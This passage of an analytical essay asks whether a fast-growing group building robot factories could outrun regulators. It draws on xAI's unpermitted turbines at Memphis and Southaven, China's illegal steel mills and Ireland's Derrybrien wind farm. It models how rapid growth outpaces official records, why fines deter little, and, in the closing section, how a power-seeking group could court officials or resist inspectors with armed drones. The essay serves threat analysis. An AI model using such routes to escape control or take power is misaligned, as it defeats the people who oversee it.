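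Power use makes rapid growth even harder to miss. With 64 factories of 60 MW each, the group would use 3.8 GW. After ten doublings, it would have 1,024 factories and use about 61 GW, well above Britain's peak demand. The authorities would know about the factories long before then, although they might take them for a successful ordinary business.

Fast growth also makes information go out of date. If the number of factories doubles every year, a list that was complete two months ago still includes almost 90% of them, but one that was complete two years ago includes only a quarter. A government that compared new buildings with its permit records as often as Taiwan checks its satellite images could keep up with unapproved construction, but it might take longer to work out what the buildings were for. If that took two to three years, as the public exposure of Fordow's enrichment plant did, there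 would by then be four to eight times as many factories.

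## What happened to builders who went ahead without approval

Mississippi's environmental agency learned of xAI's plan for gas turbines at Southaven a week before the first ones arrived. A year later the site had 69 of them, none with an air permit. Elon Musk founded xAI, an AI company, and SpaceX bought it in early 2026. Because the company told the state its plans, the state didn't have to detect the turbines itself, and the case tests only its enforcement.

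### Colossus in Memphis

xAI's first large data centre, Colossus, is in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. An xAI subsidiary began leasing the site on 22 March 2024, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organisation filed in its later lawsuit over Southaven. Musk announced on 22 July that the company had started training AI on 100,000 chips there. That is 122 days, the figure xAI gives for the build. Crews were fitting out an existing building, so the time isn't comparable with Tesla's new factories.

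At first, the local utility could supply only a small part of the power. If 10,000 chips need about 10 MW, as in the estimate for hidden data centres, 100,000 need about 100 MW. By August 2024 xAI had brought in 16 gas turbines with a capacity of about 105 MW. The NAACP alleges that it had 35 turbines with a capacity of 421 MW by the end of March 2025.

xAI started running the turbines without applying for a permit, relying on an exemption that it said covered the first 364 days, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. Environmental lawyers complained to the county health department in August 2024. The company later applied for a permit for 15 turbines, and the department granted it in July 2025, two weeks after the NAACP threatened to sue. xAI removed the other 20, IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* (2026)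 reports.

xAI ran turbines for about 11 months before it had a permit for any of them, then got approval for a smaller and cleaner set. The permit limits that set to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, below the thresholds for a major source. The NAACP alleges that an xAI vice-president said at a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus.

### The turbines at Southaven

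The next turbines went up less than ten miles away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, Colossus 2. xAI wrote to the state on 25 July 2025, saying it could run them without permits. The state agreed four days later, on condition that each turbine stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months.

| Date | Event | Time since the first turbines arrived |
|---|---|---|
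| 29 July 2025 | The state exempts the turbines | 3 days before |
| 1 August 2025 | The first three turbines arrive | – |
| 31 October 2025 | Aerial photographs show 18 turbines | 3 months |
| 15 January 2026 | EPA publishes its rule on turbines | 5½ months |
| 14 April 2026 | The NAACP sues | 8½ months |
| 15 June 2026 | The Justice Department asks the judge to dismiss the case | 10½ months |
| 31 August 2026 | xAI has removed the first 11 turbines | 13 months |
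| 30 October 2026 | The judge rejects the trailer exemption | 15 months |
| July 2027 | xAI is due to remove the last turbine | About 24 months |

EPA wrote in its January 2026 rule that a turbine on a trailer can still count as stationary, and stationary sources need permits. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* notes that the rule set emission standards, so the two sides may dispute how far it governs construction permits. The rule was also general and made no finding against xAI. Nearly two weeks after the rule, reporters flew a drone with a thermal camera over Southaven and filmed more than a dozen unpermitted turbines running. A former head of air enforcement at EPA told them this broke the law, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*.

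By then the site had 27 temporary turbines with a capacity of at least 495 MW. In March the state gave xAI a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines and 1,200 MW, but the permit doesn't cover the temporary turbines. The NAACP estimates that the temporary turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The permit limits the permanent plant to 423 tons, so the temporary turbines could emit almost ten times as much per megawatt.

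xAI kept adding turbines despite the lawsuit. It had 57 temporary turbines by June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and 69 at the peak, according to Hardiman's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (2026).

In July, SpaceXAI and Mississippi agreed a schedule for removing all the unpermitted gas turbines, which the company said would take a year (Campbell, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, 2026). Environmental groups objected that the agreement allowed another year of illegal pollution (Memphis Flyer, *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*). The state also let some turbines run for five months beyond its 12-month limit because the permanent turbines were late (Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss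 NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026).

The same agency acted quickly over a different permit. At a meeting on 15 July 2026, its staff realised that xAI had started building on about 30 acres at Southaven without the permits that protect streams from construction runoff. They inspected the next day and sent violation notices on 10 August. The agency's officials had been dealing with the company regularly, but work on one of the properties seemed to have begun around the start of the year, about six months before they noticed.

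### The lawsuit and the military's chatbot

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters. For most violations they must give 60 days' notice, and EPA or the state can block the suit by bringing and diligently pursuing its own case. The NAACP gave notice on 13 February 2026 and sued on the day the notice period ended. It asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day. On 6 May it also asked for an order stopping the turbines while the case continues.

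The federal government sided with xAI rather than suing it. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that American forces depend on a version of Grok. A Pentagon official said the model had helped them fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He called it one of only three advanced AI models suitable for critical work on classified networks. Mississippi's governor also asked for the case to end.

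The Justice Department argued that the Act lets the government join any citizen suit, and that this must include the right to end the suit. It also argued that the NAACP was in effect enforcing the law on the government's behalf, because penalties go to the US Treasury, and that the Constitution gives the president the power to decide when not to enforce the law.

Judge Debra Brown let the government join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI on 19 October but refused to dismiss it. She found that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when federal and state governments decline to act. She also wrote that the government's national security concerns weren't relevant to her decision, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

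On 30 October the judge refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, and that citizens who sue in their own name over harm to themselves aren't using the president's powers (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). The state agency replied that it wasn't a party to the case and that the order didn't bind it (La Nación, *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*).

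The judge hasn't yet decided whether xAI must pay. In early November she still had not ruled on the NAACP's six-month-old request to stop the turbines. At the end of the month, the government asked for permission to appeal against her refusal to dismiss the case (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026).

xAI may stop needing the turbines before any court orders it to switch them off. By 1 December the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company, had connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Musk said this would add almost a gigawatt, though the power company didn't confirm the figure, according to Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*. Removing the turbines wouldn't necessarily end the case, because citizens can also sue over repeated violations in the past. But xAI would already have had the benefit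 of the power.

### What a fine costs compared with waiting

xAI has announced a $20 billion investment at Southaven. If its owners expect a return of 10% a year, leaving that much equipment idle costs them about $5.5 million a day. The maximum penalty for one violation is $124,426 a day, about one forty-fourth as much.

If the judge imposed the maximum penalty for every day from 1 August 2025 to the end of July 2027, one continuous violation would cost $91 million. The NAACP makes three claims, and the maximum penalty on all three would total $272 million, or 1.4% of the investment.

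Not all of the $20 billion depends on the temporary turbines. But even if a judge imposed the maximum penalty on all three claims, running the turbines would be financially worthwhile if it kept more than about $1.4 billion of equipment from standing idle. At the ratio used above, 495 MW can power about 495,000 advanced chips, which would cost roughly $10 billion at $20,000 each. This comparison leaves out the cost of fuel, turbine hire and lawyers, but it also uses a far harsher penalty than judges usually impose.

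The likely fine for building without the water permits is even smaller. The state can charge up to $25,000 a day, and the company told investors the total might reach $6.1 million, which is 244 days at the maximum rate.

A fixed daily fine deters a fast-growing builder less than an ordinary one. For a factory that costs $500 million and returns 10% a year, opening a day early is worth about $137,000. That is slightly more than the maximum daily penalty for one violation, so an ordinary owner would gain almost nothing by breaking the law. If the factory returns 79% a year, as in Binder's calculation for plants staffed around the clock, a day is worth about $1.1 million and the penalty is only 11% of that. Judges must consider how much a polluter gained from the violation, but they can't fine more than the daily maximum.

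A court order to stop is different, because the owner loses the whole value of each day the site is stopped, however large. An owner who expects such an order within weeks has little reason to build without a permit. At Southaven, xAI operated for 15 months before a judge even ruled on its main defense. In that time, a builder whose factories doubled every year would have grown to 2.4 times as many.

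### China's illegal steel mills

Hundreds of illegal steel mills in China operated for much longer than xAI's turbines, then closed within months of each other. The national government had banned the kind of steel they made by the early 2000s. The mills melted scrap in induction furnaces, which heat metal with a magnetic field but can't remove impurities, so the steel varied in strength. Construction firms bought it as cheap reinforcing bar.

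The mills didn't appear in the production statistics because they didn't report to the statistics bureau, and many sold steel without tax invoices. Yet local officials and power companies almost certainly knew about them. Melting a tonne of steel this way takes very roughly 600 kilowatt-hours, so a mill that made 500,000 tonnes a year would draw 34 MW on average, more than half as much as the imaginary plant for robot parts. The mills brought local jobs and government income, and closing them would mainly have helped competitors elsewhere.

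In 2016 China's national government began cutting steel capacity to raise prices and reduce pollution, but mills that ignored the limits threatened the programme. In November it sent investigators to Huada, an illegal producer in Jiangsu province, and then disciplined more than a hundred people there, including a vice-governor. In January 2017 officials gave every illegal mill in the country until 30 June to close.

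The authorities closed more than 600 companies with a combined capacity of about 140 million tonnes a year. That was more than the annual output of Japan, then the world's second-largest steel producer. Owners had to remove the furnaces and the transformers that powered them, which made it harder to restart in secret. Official steel output still rose in 2017 because the closed mills had never been in the figures and legal mills made up for the lost supply.

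The national government already had the law it needed to close the mills, and local people already knew where they were. The closures came about 15 years after the ban, but the national deadline came only seven months after the Huada investigation. Enforcement changed when the national government decided that the mills were obstructing its plans and punished local officials for protecting them.

### A wind farm in Ireland

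One large European project sought approval after construction and failed to get it. In 2003 a subsidiary of ESB, Ireland's state-owned electricity company, began building a wind farm at Derrybrien, County Galway. The project had planning permission, but nobody had properly assessed its environmental effects. That October the work set off a huge landslide of peat, which polluted a river and killed fish. The company finished the 70 turbines anyway, and they began producing power in 2006, with a capacity of about 60 MW.

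The European Commission took Ireland to the EU's highest court, which ruled in July 2008 that the country had broken the law on environmental assessment. The judges also criticised Ireland for routinely letting builders legalise finished projects, because this gave builders a reason to skip the assessment. EU law allows approval after the fact only in exceptional cases.

Ireland created a stricter procedure for late approvals, but ESB kept running the wind farm without one. In November 2019 the court fined Ireland €5 million, plus €15,000 for each day until it complied. ESB then applied for late approval, but the planning board refused it in February 2022, and the company announced it would close the wind farm permanently. The Irish state paid the fines, which had reached about €17 million.

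| Case | From start of work to official finding | From finding to shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Southaven | 15 months, for a ruling on the exemption only | No order yet; the last turbine is due to leave after 9 months |
| Derrybrien wind farm | About 5 years | More than 13 years |
| Chinese induction furnaces | Already illegal under the earlier ban | About 15 years from the ban, or 7 months from the Huada investigation |

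Other governments have been more forgiving. In 2019 Taiwan's legislature let owners of low-pollution factories built on farmland before May 2016 apply for legal status that can last until 2040. German officials should normally order the closure or removal of a plant that lacks its emissions permit, but the owner can apply for the missing permit. Builders therefore have some reason to expect that a finished factory, with jobs and customers, will be easier to get approved than an unbuilt one. EPA limits the laying of foundations before an air permit is issued because of a similar concern that work already done will make the permit harder to refuse.

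### Why some builders were stopped

How soon a builder had to stop depended mainly on whether a powerful official wanted it to. Mississippi's agency had told xAI that the turbines were lawful, so acting against them would have meant admitting a mistake. The agency had given no such assurance about the water permits, and it sent notices within four weeks of finding out. In China, county officials gained from the steel mills, but the national government did not.

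At Southaven, nobody would have tested the state's exemption in court if private citizens had not sued. Their right to sue has limits, though. The NAACP could sue under the Clean Air Act because some of its members live near the turbines and breathe the pollution. The neighbours of a robot factory that ran on solar power and emitted little might have no such claim, even if the factory's owner had skipped other approvals.

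The right could also weaken. If the Justice Department wins on appeal, the federal government could end private suits against any polluter it wanted to protect. In *Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects the outcome to affect citizen suits well beyond data centres, and Greenberg Traurig notes that nearly every major federal environmental law has a similar provision.

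xAI's usefulness to the military brought it the Justice Department's help. It had also courted the president. When Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, promised Trump that xAI would develop 1.2 GW of power for Colossus 2, she told him that the company wanted to be on his team, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. A group that multiplied robot factories openly could do the same, by selling the government machines it came to rely on. Officials would then find it hardest to close the factories when there were most of them.

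If a government instead saw the group as a threat, officials could easily justify closing its factories over missing permits, and they could ask the utility to cut the power. The Chinese closures show that a determined government can shut hundreds of large plants in half a year.

These cases are an imperfect guide to what would happen to a group that wants to seize power. xAI and the steelmakers broke or allegedly broke rules on pollution and capacity, but nobody suspected them of planning to overthrow a government. Officials who believed evidence of such a plan would probably move much faster than Mississippi or Ireland did. The owners also had no means of resisting. Chinese steelmakers removed their furnaces when inspectors came, but a group with its own armed drones might refuse to let inspectors in.
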